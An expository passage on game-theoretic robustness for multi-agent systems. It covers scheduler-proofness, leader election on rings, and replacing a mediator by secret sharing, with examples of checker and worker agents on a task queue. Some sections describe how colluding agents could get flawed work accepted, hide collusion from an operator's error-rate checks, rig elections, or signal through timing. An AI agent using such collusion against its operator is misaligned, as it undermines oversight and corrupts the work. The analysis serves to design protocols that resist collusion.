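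The analysis can therefore put the rational deviators, the malicious players and the timing of every delivery under a single adversary's control. That adversary knows everything its members know, as well as who is writing to whom across the system. It can't read messages between honest players, because honest players don't send the extra empty messages that would reveal the content.

This code is impractical. If there are a million possible messages, sending one might take 999,999 empty messages. Abraham and colleagues mention that players could shorten the code by also sending empty messages to other agents, but they only need to show that communication is possible. A yes-or-no signal takes a single empty message, and one such signal is enough to prove a result that matters to anyone designing rewards.

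### Why a robust equilibrium cannot reward speed

In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with *k* at least 1, every player's expected payoff is the same under every scheduler. Abraham and colleagues call this property *scheduler-proofness*. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives a short proof by contradiction.

Suppose that when everyone follows the protocol, worker A's expected payoff is 2 under scheduler e₁ and 5 under scheduler e₂. A third scheduler, e₃, gives A the first turn, then behaves like e₂ if A uses that turn to send itself an empty message and like e₁ otherwise. A then expects 2 from following the protocol and 5 from sending the message, so the profile is not an ex post equilibrium. If the protocol already requires A to message itself, two messages can serve as the signal instead.

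A single rational player can carry out this deviation, so *k* = 1 is enough. A malicious player could use the same signal to trigger delays that hurt another player, so a *t*-immune profile must protect honest players from the scheduler and the deviators acting together. Under the approximate conditions, a player's expected payoff in an ε-(k,t)-robust profile can vary with the scheduler, but by less than ε.

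Payoffs in an equilibrium can't depend on the scheduler, which rules out any worthwhile prize for being first. In an example from *Communication games*, *n* players each send an empty message to a mediator on their first turn. The mediator announces whose message arrived first, and everyone plays that player's number. The player whose number is played most often gets 1 and the others get 0. The scheduler determines whose message arrives first, and therefore who wins, so the profile can't be an equilibrium.

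A player can profit by deviating if the scheduler normally delivers messages in random order but puts a player first when that player alone has sent two messages. With seven players, sending a second message raises a player's probability of winning from 1/7 to 1 if the others follow the protocol.

On the queue, this rules out paying a bonus to the first checker to vote or giving a well-paid task to the first worker to claim it. An operator could instead pick the winner at random from the fixed list of seven workers, whether or not their claims have arrived. Each worker then has a 1/7 chance, however long messages are delayed.

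A rule that doesn't look like a race can also make an author's expected credit depend on message delays, which the operator may dislike. Suppose the operator decides each result by majority as soon as five of the six votes are in, and one checker is stricter than the others. An author's chance of acceptance is higher when the strict checker votes last, because that vote isn't counted. The author could gain credit by keeping that checker busy.

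Scheduler-proofness applies to the players' expected payoffs, so the outcome can still vary with message timing. *Communication games* describes a mediator that counts its turns before the first message arrives and uses the count to choose an equilibrium from a list. This is stable as long as each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium on the list, even though the scheduler decides which one they play. This is a weakness for an operator who isn't one of the players. Timing could decide whether the operator gets careful or poor work without affecting any worker's credit, and the profile would still count as robust.

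### What unpredictable delay gives a coalition

Because silence looks the same as delay, a colluder can hold back a message for a while without giving itself away. Silence also affects which agents the computation includes, as *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) explains. A protocol that tolerates *t* malicious agents has to finish even if *t* agents never speak. But the scheduler can delay *t* honest agents until everyone else has finished, and the others can't distinguish them from malicious agents that never took part. The adversary can therefore pick any group of at least *n* − *t* agents and have the computation ignore everyone else.

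Suppose two of the six checkers collude to get a flawed result accepted, and the four honest ones all vote to reject it. If all six votes are counted, the colluders lose four to two. But a queue that has to keep working when two checkers are silent must be able to decide on four votes. If the two colluders vote promptly and two honest checkers are slow, the first four votes split two to two. This is the basic reason that replacing a trusted coordinator takes more honest agents in an asynchronous system.

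Colluders also gain from reading other agents' messages before sending their own. *Communication games* describes an online second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the two highest bids are 100 and 60, so the seller would receive 60. If the seller sees the bid of 100, it can insert a fake bid of 99 under another name and raise the price to 99. In a synchronous auction, all the bids arrive at once, so the seller has to guess. A fake bid of 50 achieves nothing, and a fake bid of 110 wins the auction and leaves the seller without a sale.

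Waiting can also make collusion on the queue harder to detect. Suppose an author has one accomplice among the six checkers, and each of the other five wrongly accepts a flawed result 20% of the time, independently of the rest. A result needs four accepting votes, so the accomplice's vote matters only when exactly three of the others accept, which happens about 5% of the time. If votes are simultaneous, the accomplice has to accept every flawed result to change the outcome in those cases. If it can see the other five votes before casting its own, it can vote honestly the other 95% of the time and help the author just as much. An operator who looks for checkers with unusual error rates would then find very little evidence of the collusion.

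### When the talk never ends

A checker may wait for a message that a colluder never sends, and so never vote. A player that waits forever is in *deadlock*, and one that exchanges messages forever without making a move is in *livelock*. The payoffs depend on every player's move, so the analyst has to decide what move to assign to a player who never makes one.

In the *default-move* approach, the rules assign a move to any player who fails to choose. For example, the operator might count every missing vote as a rejection. The default can make silence useful to a coalition. If missing votes counted as acceptances, colluders could pass bad work without voting for it. With rejection as the default, three silent checkers can block any result, but they could also do that by voting to reject.

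In the other approach, each player's strategy includes a kind of will, with instructions for what move to make on its behalf if the talk never ends. Those instructions can depend on everything the player has seen. On the queue, a checker might leave an instruction to accept the result if the tests have passed and to reject it otherwise. Abraham and colleagues credit the idea to *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003). *Long Cheap Talk* studies conversations between two players, one of whom is better informed, and shows that long conversations can achieve more than a single message.

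Abraham and colleagues think each approach suits different settings. Wills make sense if somebody is there to execute them. Defaults fit better in a game version of Byzantine agreement, the problem of getting honest agents to settle on one value despite malicious ones. If a malicious agent can stop another from moving in any finite time, they argue, the blocked agent shouldn't get to move after the talk ends. The choice also affects deterrence, because honest players can write a punishment into their wills, whereas a default move deters only if it happens to be a punishment.

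Wills are harder to use in practice than in the model. An executor can never be sure that a conversation will not resume, so a real queue would have to execute the wills after a time limit, and would sometimes do so when a worker was only slow.

### Real delays and message batches

It may seem excessive to require an equilibrium to hold even against a scheduler that helps a coalition by counting empty messages. Real delays come from long tests and busy machines, not from a scheduler colluding with the workers. An operator that owns the queue also largely controls the scheduling, since it decides when to pass messages on.

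The method lets the analyst prove a result for a limited class of schedulers rather than every conceivable one, and an operator who controls delivery can try to keep its queue in that class. Assuming that the order of delivery never depends on what the workers send excludes e₃, and the proof of scheduler-proofness no longer works. The operator could then give a task to the sender of a randomly chosen claim, ignoring duplicates, and workers would gain nothing by sending extra messages.

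But a queue has to be designed so that what the agents send doesn't affect timing. On an ordinary queue, long messages take longer to process and a worker with a full inbox falls behind, so the agents' messages affect when things happen even though nobody intended it. The empty-message code is an extreme case of this effect, which real systems have in milder forms. It would be a mistake to drop the worst-case assumption just because no one is manipulating the network.

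A more practical way to restrict the scheduler is to batch messages into rounds. Some agent software already does this, including LangGraph, a framework for building agent applications. According to LangChain's documentation, each LangGraph step selects the agents or functions that should act, runs them in parallel, and only then applies their updates. No agent or function sees the others' updates until the next step.

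Batching restores much of the protection against collusion that is lost in asynchronous systems. If all the votes on a result go into one batch, the accomplice can't find out whether its vote matters before casting it. If all the bids go into one batch, a seller who can't see the other bids early has to guess them again. Arrival order within a batch doesn't matter as long as the operator ignores it when handing out rewards. This applies only to messages that go through the queue, and workers with another channel can still talk during a step.

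The operator still has to decide when to close the batch, choosing between waiting for a silent worker and leaving out a slow one. LangGraph ends a step when every part has finished, when one part fails, or when a time limit runs out. If a single failure ends the step, a worker can end it early by failing on purpose. If six honest checkers each have an independent 5% chance of missing the time limit, about 26% of batches will lack at least one honest vote.

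Accepting late votes would solve that problem but again let a colluder wait until the batch is open, read the other votes and then cast its own. The operator therefore has to reject late votes from everyone, honest or not. If it wants to rely on a guarantee for synchronous systems, it should count the honest workers who may miss the time limit among the *t* whose behaviour it can't predict. A longer limit reduces that number but slows every decision.

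Simultaneous action can also cause deadlock among agents that aren't colluding. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on the dining philosophers problem. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side at once, they all wait forever for the other one. With five agents acting simultaneously and unable to communicate, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six models tested never deadlocked, although the samples were too small to rule out a true rate of up to about 16%.

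A single exchange of messages just before the agents committed made no statistically detectable difference, but changing the number of communication rounds, the strategy in the prompt and the size of the group brought Gemini's rate close to zero. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better, but the problem comes from identical agents making the same choice at the same time, and workers copied from one model are likely to do that too. An operator might therefore batch votes and bids but let workers claim shared files one at a time, in random order.

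## A worked case: choosing a leader on an asynchronous ring

An operator can assign a sought-after job fairly by drawing one of seven agents at random. Without a trusted operator, the agents must make the draw themselves, a task known as *fair leader election*. Each of *n* agents must become leader with probability 1/*n*, and all must agree on the result. In the case below, the agents form a one-way ring, where each agent receives messages only from the agent before it and sends them only to the agent after it.

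The agents may disagree about who should lead, but each likes any leader at least as much as having none. Afek, Ginzberg and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Computing Building Blocks for Rational Agents*, call this *solution preference*. Any agent can therefore punish cheating by refusing to name a leader, which makes the election fail for everyone.

### Adding up random numbers

In the simplest protocol, each of the seven workers announces a random number from 0 to 6. Everyone adds up the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 7. If the remainder is between 1 and 6, the worker with that number becomes leader, and if it is 0, worker 7 does. The remainder is uniformly random if at least one worker picks at random and the others choose their numbers without knowing that pick. Even six colluders therefore can't influence the result if everyone announces at the same moment.

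In an asynchronous system, one worker can rig the result by waiting to see the others' numbers, because to them it just looks slow. Suppose worker 2 waits until it has the other six numbers, which add up to 18. It then announces 5, which makes the total 23 and the remainder 2, so worker 2 becomes leader.

### Holding each message back

*Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2013) proposed a remedy for the ring. Each agent gives its number to the next agent, who withholds it at first and later checks that it hasn't changed. Two neighbours can cheat by skipping the check, so the paper also has a version in which each number travels *k* agents along the ring before the numbers are revealed. The paper claimed that this version resists every coalition of *k* agents when *n* > 2*k*.

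Afek and colleagues simplified the protocol, which then works as follows:

1. Each worker picks a random number and stores it. Worker 1 starts by sending its number to worker 2.
2. When any other worker receives a number, it sends on the one it has in store and stores the new one. Worker 1 passes on each number immediately.
3. After receiving *n* numbers, each worker checks that the last one is its own. If it is, the worker adds up all *n* and takes the remainder. If not, it refuses to name a leader.

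With four workers, whose numbers are d₁ to d₄, the messages are:

| Round | Worker 1 sends | Worker 2 sends | Worker 3 sends | Worker 4 sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ |
| 2 | d₄ | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
| 3 | d₃ | d₄ | d₁ | d₂ |
| 4 | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ | d₁ |

Suppose worker 3 wants to cheat. Its last three messages have to be d₂, d₁ and d₄, or one of the other workers will get the wrong number at the end and refuse to name a leader. It can freely choose only its first message, when it has seen only d₂. If it waits for more numbers, the whole ring stops, because worker 4 sends nothing until it hears from worker 3. Worker 3 therefore has to commit to a number before it knows d₁ or d₄, so the total stays random.

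### How three of seven workers can choose the leader

The protocol resists a single cheating agent on a ring of three or more. But in *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks*, Yifrach and Mansour (2018) found that fairly small coalitions can control it completely.

In the attack, the colluders contribute no numbers and forward every message immediately instead of storing it, so the honest workers' numbers travel around the ring faster than they should. After forwarding *n* − *k* messages, each of the *k* colluders knows all *n* − *k* honest numbers and still has *k* messages left to send. It needs one of these to correct the total and one for each honest worker between it and the next colluder, because each of those workers expects its own number back. The attack therefore works whenever there are at most *k* − 1 honest workers between each colluder and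 the next.

Suppose workers 2, 5 and 7 collude on a ring of seven. The gaps contain two, one and one honest workers.

| Colluder | Forwards | Then sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker 2 | d₁, d₆, d₄, d₃ | correction, d₄, d₃ |
| Worker 5 | d₄, d₃, d₁, d₆ | correction, 0, d₆ |
| Worker 7 | d₆, d₄, d₃, d₁ | correction, 0, d₁ |

Each colluder picks its correction so that its seven messages add up to the remainder the coalition wants. Workers 1, 3, 4 and 6 each get their own number back as the last message, calculate the same total and elect the coalition's choice. Worker 3 also sees its own number earlier, as the fourth message it receives, but the protocol checks only the last one.

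Three colluders among seven satisfy the claimed condition *n* > 2*k*. Yifrach and Mansour analysed the simplified protocol, but the same ideas break the original one. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) withdrew the claim for rings in the journal version of *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election*, though its closing discussion still repeats it, apparently by oversight. The remaining result covers colluders who sit next to one another. They face a single long stretch of honest workers and can't influence the draw if they make up less than half the ring.

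### How the threshold grows with the ring

If the colluders space themselves evenly, the gaps between them are short enough once *k* is at least √*n*, which means four colluders on a ring of 15.

Three colluders are enough if they are spaced unevenly, with gaps of six, four and two honest workers. The colluder before the gap of six forwards six messages and then sends two zeros. The zeros push two more numbers out of the honest workers' stores, so the next colluder receives more messages than it otherwise would. The second and third colluders each add two zeros as well. As a result, the first colluder has sent only eight messages when it receives the last of the 12 honest numbers. It uses its remaining seven for one correction and the six numbers that the workers after it will check. In general, *k* colluders can do this on any ring of up to *k* + *k*(*k*² − 1)/2 agents, so 2*n*^(1/3) colluders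 are always enough.

Colluders in random positions can also control the result if there are on the order of √(*n* log *n*) of them. They don't need to know how many of them there are, because each can learn how many honest numbers are in circulation by forwarding messages until the sequence starts to repeat.

Yifrach and Mansour prove that on a ring of *n* workers, coalitions of up to ¼*n*^(1/4) can gain almost nothing, wherever they sit. In a coalition of size *k* this small, if one colluder gets more than about 2*k*² messages ahead of another, honest workers will probably notice. At least one colluder is followed by a stretch of honest workers much longer than 2*k*². By the time that colluder learns anything about the number of the first worker in the stretch, it has already committed to the rest of its messages.

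Yifrach and Mansour also propose a modified protocol, PhaseAsyncLead, which keeps the workers more closely in step. In each round, one worker sends a second secret number around the ring, everyone else passes it on immediately, and the sender checks that it comes back unchanged. On its own, this addition weakens the protocol, because four colluders can use the extra messages to pass partial sums to one another. They therefore replace the sum with a random function, fixed in advance, whose inputs are all the original numbers and most of the extra ones, which makes partial sums useless. The modified protocol resists coalitions of up to √*n*/10, but an evenly spaced coalition of √*n* + 3 can still break it.

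On a ring of a million agents, these results give:

| Protocol and position of colluders | Coalition size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffered, any positions | up to 7 | almost no influence |
| Buffered, chosen positions | 126 or more | full control |
| Buffered, evenly spaced | 1,000 or more | full control |
| Buffered, random positions | roughly 3,700, ignoring constant factors | full control, very probably |
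| Modified, any positions | up to 100 | almost no influence |
| Modified, evenly spaced | 1,003 | almost full control |

Yifrach and Mansour leave open what coalitions of 8 to 125 agents that choose their own positions can do against the buffered protocol. They conjecture that the true threshold is proportional to *n*^(1/3), as in their best attack.

The attacks matter more than the guarantees for systems of realistic size. The bound on bias in the ¼*n*^(1/4) theorem exceeds 1 for rings of fewer than about 20,000 agents, so it is only informative for larger ones. The guarantee for the modified protocol doesn't cover even two colluders on a ring of fewer than 400 agents. The modified protocol is also hard to build as specified. The proof shows that almost any random function would work but doesn't construct one, and a full table of such a function's values would be far too large to store.

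### Networks that reduce to trees

More connections between agents make collusion easier to resist. If every agent can message every other, Abraham and colleagues' protocol elects a leader fairly despite *k* colluders whenever *n* > 2*k*. Each agent splits its random number into shares, one per agent, so that *k* shares reveal nothing about it. The agents combine and reveal shares only after everyone has confirmed receiving theirs, when it is too late to change a number. Abraham and colleagues also prove that no protocol can resist more colluders, on a ring or on a fully connected network, if the colluders have unlimited computing power.

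Yifrach and Mansour generalise this impossibility result. If a network can be divided into connected groups of at most *k* agents so that the links between groups form a tree, with no loops, then every election protocol on that network can be manipulated by some coalition of at most *k* agents.

The proof starts with two agents, A and B, who toss a coin by exchanging messages. Working backwards from the end of the conversation shows that either A can force heads or B can force tails. If it is A's turn and some message leads to a position where A can force heads, A can force heads by sending it. If there is no such message, B can force tails whatever A sends. The same argument shows that either A can force tails or B can force heads. So one of them can always force at least one result.

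The proof for a larger tree starts with an agent at the end of a branch and its only neighbour. If the end agent can force a result, the proof is complete. If not, the two-agent argument implies that the neighbour can force either result on it, so one can remove the end agent and repeat the argument on the smaller tree. The result extends to groups because a colluding group can act as a single agent on the tree.

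If the election were fair, the agents could get a fair coin toss by checking whether the leader's number is odd or even. The coalition may control only whether that number is odd or even, but this is enough to make the election unfair.

Any connected network can be divided roughly in half, so a coalition of half the agents (rounded up) is always enough to manipulate any draw. In some networks, much smaller coalitions are enough. If 30 agents work in six teams of five and the teams form a chain, some coalition of at most five can manipulate any draw. If workers communicate only through one coordinating agent, the network is a tree, and a single agent is enough.

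The theorem does not lower the *n*/2 limit for rings. Dividing a ring into three or more stretches gives a smaller ring, so the only useful division is into two halves. This leaves a wide gap between the √*n*/10 colluding agents that the modified protocol tolerates and the *n*/2 that no protocol can tolerate. Abraham and colleagues conjecture that some ring protocol can resist a coalition containing a fixed fraction of the ring's agents.

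### Relaxing the assumptions

Yifrach and Mansour assume that message delays don't depend on what the messages contain. This assumption matters little on a one-way ring, because each agent acts only when a message arrives and has one incoming link, which delivers messages in order. Delays therefore don't change what anyone computes. If a link could reorder messages, an honest agent might receive its own number too early and wrongly refuse to name a leader. When agents have several incoming links, a scheduler that reacts to message contents could reveal an honest agent's secret to a colluder through the order of deliveries.

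The assumption that colluders have no *side channel*, so they can communicate only along the ring, is far more important. Suppose workers 2 and 6 collude on a ring of seven and can message each other privately. Once worker 2 has sent three messages, the two colluders have together received all five honest numbers. Worker 2 still has four messages left to send, enough for a correction and the three numbers that workers 3, 4 and 5 will check, and worker 6 has more than enough. Two colluders on nearly opposite sides can do this on a ring of any size, so the buffered protocol isn't even 2-resilient if coalition members can talk privately. Agents that can read a clock may not need a separate channel, because a colluder can signal to the next colluder by pausing between messages.

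Honest agents must also be unable to negotiate. Otherwise a cheat could announce that it will name itself leader whatever happens, and the others might go along to avoid having no leader. Yifrach and Mansour rule this out by assuming that honest agents run a fixed program. Abraham and colleagues instead show that a rational agent that detects a deviation would carry out the threat to refuse to elect a leader if all leaderless outcomes are equally bad for it and it believes that another agent has already refused.

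Solution preference is doubtful when a failed election just leads to another one. If the others keep agreeing to a new draw, a worker that refuses to accept any leader but itself will eventually win, after seven attempts on average. Abraham and colleagues leave repeated elections as an open problem. Even agents that do prefer some leader to none may skip work that they expect others to do. Afek and colleagues show that an agent that wants to send fewer messages may not bother to start the original protocol, hoping that another agent will.

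The workers also need to know the size of the ring. Otherwise, one worker in a ring of seven could invent two extra neighbours and act for all three, which would raise its chance of winning from 1/7 to 3/9.

Finally, the impossibility results assume that colluders can break any code. If they can't, each agent can first send the others a *commitment*, which works like a number in a sealed envelope, and open it only after every commitment has arrived. The commitments must also prevent an agent from basing its number on someone else's sealed one. Abraham and colleagues show that no coalition of fewer than *n* agents on a ring can then gain more than a negligible amount. For agents that can run standard cryptography, this is a much better choice than buffering, but it still requires every agent to respond, so a single crash can stop the election.

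## How many honest agents can replace a trusted coordinator

A trusted mediator could have settled the leader election by drawing a name, and it makes many other problems just as easy. Abraham and colleagues give the example of Byzantine agreement, where each agent sends its value to the mediator, which then sends everyone the majority value. Without a mediator, agents can often get the same result by exchanging messages, as long as enough of them are honest.

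### When a system has a mediator

A mediator takes away several of a coalition's advantages. If the checkers on the queue send their votes to a mediator that announces only whether the result ships, an accomplice can't read the other votes before casting its own or tell different colleagues different things. It can also give some agents instructions that the others don't see. In the three-player version of matching pennies, for example, a mediator could toss the hidden coin that players 1 and 2 need for a stable outcome.

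An operator who owns all the workers usually has a mediator in the task queue, which is ordinary software that the workers can't alter. A language model that assigns tasks to other agents is a weaker candidate for mediator, because it may be one of the *t* malicious agents.

Agents that belong to different owners often have no mediator. Suppose purchasing agents from 13 firms are dividing delivery slots at a shared warehouse. No firm wants a competitor's software to collect everyone's private costs, and a neutral company would charge for the service and might cheat. The agents can then use only *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding.

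### What counts as a replacement

The theory adds communication to the underlying game, in which agents may have private information such as test results. In the mediator game, the agents can talk to a mediator before they move. In the cheap-talk game, they can talk only to one another.

A protocol without the mediator *implements* one with the mediator if both lead to the same outcomes. With synchronous messages, this means that every combination of moves has the same probability under both protocols, whatever the agents' private information. In an asynchronous system, the scheduler also affects these probabilities, so the definition compares sets. Let D(σ, *e*) be the probabilities of all combinations of moves, for each possible state of the agents' information, when everyone follows σ and the scheduler uses strategy *e*. Then σ′ implements σ if

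{D(σ′, *e*′) : all schedulers *e*′} = {D(σ, *e*) : all schedulers *e*}.

If the set on the left is only a subset of the one on the right, σ′ *weakly implements* σ. Removing the mediator then adds no new outcomes, but it may rule out some of the old ones. Abraham and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since the missing outcomes may be ones that bad schedulers produce. An *ε-implementation* lets each distribution on one side differ from its counterpart on the other, as long as the absolute differences in probability add up to at most ε.

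Some games need only a simple protocol. In an example from *Communication games*, two agents each hold a private bit, and each earns 1 for playing the product of the two bits. They can send each other their bits and multiply them. The bounds below are for protocols that work for every game, including those where agents have good reasons to hide what they know.

### The bounds without punishment

Abraham and colleagues prove that if *n* > 4*k* + 4*t*, the agents can implement any (k,t)-robust equilibrium of an asynchronous mediator game by cheap talk, and the resulting protocol is also (k,t)-robust. An earlier result for synchronous systems requires only *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*. That bound is also enough in an asynchronous system if the agents accept an ε-implementation that is ε-(k,t)-robust. All three results also hold for strong robustness.

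| Setting | Condition | Agents needed for k = 1, t = 0 | Agents needed for k = 2, t = 1 | Largest k + t with seven agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Asynchronous, exact | n > 4k + 4t | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| Asynchronous, small error | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 10 | 2 |

With two rational colluders and one malicious agent, an exact asynchronous replacement therefore needs ten honest agents, and the other two versions need seven.

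These conditions depend only on the sum *k* + *t*. This helps an operator who can't tell whether a suspect worker is rational or malicious, because the worker adds one to the sum either way. The distinction still matters for the mediator game, where the operator must first show that the intended behaviour is (k,t)-robust.

A designer can build the exact protocol without knowing the agents' payoffs, because the same protocol works for every set of payoffs under which the mediator's version is robust. The version with errors also needs a limit on the size of payoffs, because an agent may benefit from causing even a rare failure if the payoffs are large enough. In the proof, a failure probability of ε′ can add up to 2ε′*M* to a deviator's gain, where *M* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. If payoffs run from −5 to 5, as they did when the operator questioned workers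 A and B, the protocol must fail in fewer than about one run in 2,000 to keep this added gain below 0.01.

### Computing with hidden votes

The protocols use *secret sharing*, which splits numbers into shares, as in the leader election on a fully connected network. Suppose five agents want to add up their votes without revealing them, and at most one agent may deviate. They keep only remainders after dividing by 7. An agent with vote 1 picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 3, and sends agent *x* the share 1 + 3*x*. A second agent also votes 1 and picks 5.

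| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares of the first vote, 1 + 3x | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Shares of the second vote, 1 + 5x | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

No one can learn anything about a vote from one share, because each possible vote has exactly one random number that would have produced that share. Two shares are enough to recover the vote, because two points determine a line. Each agent can add the two shares it holds without talking to anyone, and the sums lie on the line 2 + *x*. When the agents reveal their sums, everyone learns that the votes add up to 2 but not who cast them.

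If agent 3 reports 1 instead of 5, the other four sums still lie on the right line. Any wrong line passes through at most one honest point and the false one, so three matching points are enough to identify the right line. In general, hiding a number from *f* deviators takes a curve of degree *f*, and recovering it takes 2*f* + 1 matching shares, because a wrong curve can match at most *f* honest shares and *f* false ones.

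Multiplication is harder because the products of shares lie on a curve of twice the degree, and the agents have to exchange more messages to bring the degree back down. Once they can add and multiply, they can compute any function of finitely many inputs, including the instructions a mediator would have sent.

*Communication games* describes the synchronous protocol for a coalition of up to *k* agents:

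1. Each agent secretly shares its private information and a random number between 1 and *N*.
2. The agents add up the random numbers, keep the remainder after dividing by *N*, and use it in place of the mediator's coin tosses. They then jointly compute shares of every agent's instruction.
3. Each agent sends agent *j* its share of *j*'s instruction, for every *j*.
4. Agent *j* recovers its instruction from 2*k* + 1 matching shares and makes that move.

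No agent can rig the sum by waiting, because it sees only shares of the others' numbers.

An asynchronous mediator is more complicated to copy, because its conversation with the agents may take many steps and may depend on when messages arrive. The agents secret-share each message they would have sent to the mediator. They run a consensus protocol to agree on when the imaginary mediator gets a turn and which messages have reached it by then. They compute its replies from the shares.

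### Why delay costs extra agents

A simplified argument shows where the numbers 3 and 4 come from. Let *f* = *k* + *t*, and suppose a deviating agent sends shares of its number to only some of the others. In a synchronous system, agents that received nothing can complain before the next round, and the others can exclude the sender if it doesn't respond. All *n* − *f* honest agents therefore end up with shares. Recovering the number takes 2*f* + 1 honest shares in the worst case, so *n* − *f* must be at least 2*f* + 1, which gives *n* > 3*f*.

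In an asynchronous system, the agents can't wait for more than *n* − *f* confirmations, because *f* deviators may never confirm. Up to *f* of those confirmations may come from deviators, so only *n* − 2*f* honest agents are certain to hold shares. Requiring this number to be at least 2*f* + 1 gives *n* > 4*f*.

Accepting a small probability of error can lower the requirement again. Agents can attach to each share a check that a forger passes only by luck. They can then discard false shares, so *f* + 1 genuine ones are enough. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* > 3*f*.

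### Turning every deviation into one against the mediator

A protocol can compute the right answer in secret and still not be an equilibrium. The standard guarantee for secure computation limits deviators to what they could have achieved against a trusted party, but some outcomes that were possible with the trusted party may no longer be possible.

In their 2019 paper, Geffner and Halpern illustrate the gap with a mediator that takes inputs from two agents and sends both agents whichever input arrives first. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the scheduler decides whether both agents output 0 or both output 1. A replacement that always used agent 1's input would add no new outcomes, but it could produce only one of the original two.

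*Bisimulation* rules out both kinds of mismatch. A cheap-talk protocol *f*-bisimulates a mediator protocol if any set of at most *f* deviators can reproduce in either game what they can do in the other. That is, for any strategy they use and any scheduler in one game, they have a strategy in the other that, under some scheduler, produces exactly the same outcome probabilities for all private information. With *f* = 0, this is the definition of implementation. Geffner and Halpern construct such protocols for *n* > 4*f*, or for *n* > 3*f* with a small error.

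Abraham and colleagues then prove robustness roughly as follows. Suppose that a coalition K deviates in the cheap-talk game while a set T of malicious agents does something else:

1. Bisimulation gives K and T a joint deviation against the mediator with the same payoffs.
2. The mediator's version is robust, so at least one member of K does no better there than it would by staying honest while T misbehaves.
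3. The payoff from staying honest doesn't depend on the scheduler, by the scheduler-proofness result above, so it makes no difference that the two games have different schedulers.
4. Bisimulation translates this honest payoff back into the cheap-talk game, so the same member of K gains nothing there either.

In the proof, bisimulation translates the deviators' strategies together, so T's counterpart in the mediator game could change depending on what K does, which would make the comparison with honest play unfair. Abraham and colleagues solve this by letting each deviator describe its plan to the scheduler through coded empty messages. The scheduler works out the matching joint strategy and sends each deviator its part. Each agent's strategy then has a translation that doesn't depend on the others.

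### Message cost and assumptions

In an asynchronous system, the number of messages has a useful limit only if the mediator is *responsive*. A responsive mediator sends messages only at the start or in reply to a message, ignores turns on which no message arrives, and uses a limited number of random bits. The expected number of messages then grows polynomially in *n* and *N* and linearly in *c*, where *N* is the maximum number of messages an honest agent sends the mediator and *c* is the number of gates in a circuit that does the mediator's calculations. A mediator that counts votes and announces the result is responsive, but one that counts its own turns before the first message arrives is not. Geffner and Halpern conjecture that simulating a mediator that isn't responsive can take an unbounded expected number of messages.

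The guarantees also require private, authenticated channels, which conflict with monitoring. An operator that records every message can combine the shares and recover every secret, so the owners would again have to trust the operator. If they accept that, they could make the operator the mediator and skip the protocol.

Honest agents must send the mediator only a bounded number of messages, chosen from a finite set. The underlying game must also be fixed in advance, with each agent moving once and receiving a payoff that depends only on the agents' private information and moves. The payoff therefore can't depend on the resources used to run the protocol or on the later value of a competitor's secret. Purchasing agents that meet again next week would break this condition, because a firm's delivery costs would be useful to its rivals then.

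For language-model agents, it would be sensible to have ordinary code handle the shares and their arithmetic, and the model supply only the vote or bid. A model that had to generate thousands of shares as text would make mistakes and would then count among the *t*. The guarantees still hold only if the owners of all but at most *k* + *t* agents run the code unmodified.

### Coalitions that notice something has gone wrong

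A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In an example from *Communication games*, A threatens to destroy the world unless B pays a dollar. If B pays, A never has to act on the threat, so this is a Nash equilibrium. *Sequential equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal at every point in the game, including points reached only if someone deviates, given what the player believes about earlier events. In the k-resilient version, no coalition of at most *k* agents can expect to gain by deviating at any point, even if its members pool what they have seen.

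This is harder to guarantee when agents replace a mediator, because a coalition may see evidence that someone else has broken the protocol. In the paper's example, which fits a small review team, five agents each choose one of five files to check. Everyone earns 1 if the team covers fewer than four files, and 0 otherwise. A mediator assigns each agent a different file at random. No agent can gain by deviating alone, because the other four still cover four files.

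Now suppose the agents replace the mediator, and one of them, agent E, receives contradictory messages. E knows that someone has deviated, and it may suspect that the deviation led two of the others to choose the same file. If E correctly guesses which file that is and chooses it too, the team covers only three files and everyone earns 1. E loses nothing if it guesses wrong, so it has a reason to deviate.

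*Communication games* solves this by giving coalitions beliefs it calls *paranoid*. When a coalition receives a message that breaks the protocol, it believes that outsiders lied only to its members and told each other the truth. It also believes that the lies were random and reveal nothing. E would then expect the other four to finish the calculation correctly and choose four different files, so it would have no reason to deviate.

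Sequential equilibrium requires beliefs to be consistent, which means that they must be the limit of what players would conclude if everyone made rare mistakes. The paper uses mistakes that are far less likely in early rounds than in later ones. Take any history in which outsiders lied to one another. One can construct another history in which the coalition saw exactly the same messages, but where the outsiders told one another the truth in the round of their first such lie. This may require more lies in later rounds, but later lies are so much more likely that the second history is overwhelmingly more probable. As mistakes become rarer, the coalition stops giving the first history any weight. (The paper's formula allows for at most *n* lies per round, although *n* agents can tell *n*(*n* − 1). A larger constant fixes this.)

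With these beliefs, agents can implement any k-resilient sequential equilibrium that uses a mediator if *n* > 3*k* in a synchronous system or *n* > 4*k* in an asynchronous one, provided that the probabilities involved are rational numbers. For a single deviator in a synchronous system, this means four agents are enough, where earlier work by Dino Gerardi needed five. In the asynchronous protocol, an agent that has lied must send the correct message before it finishes, so a coalition always expects to receive its instructions eventually. The result does not cover malicious agents.

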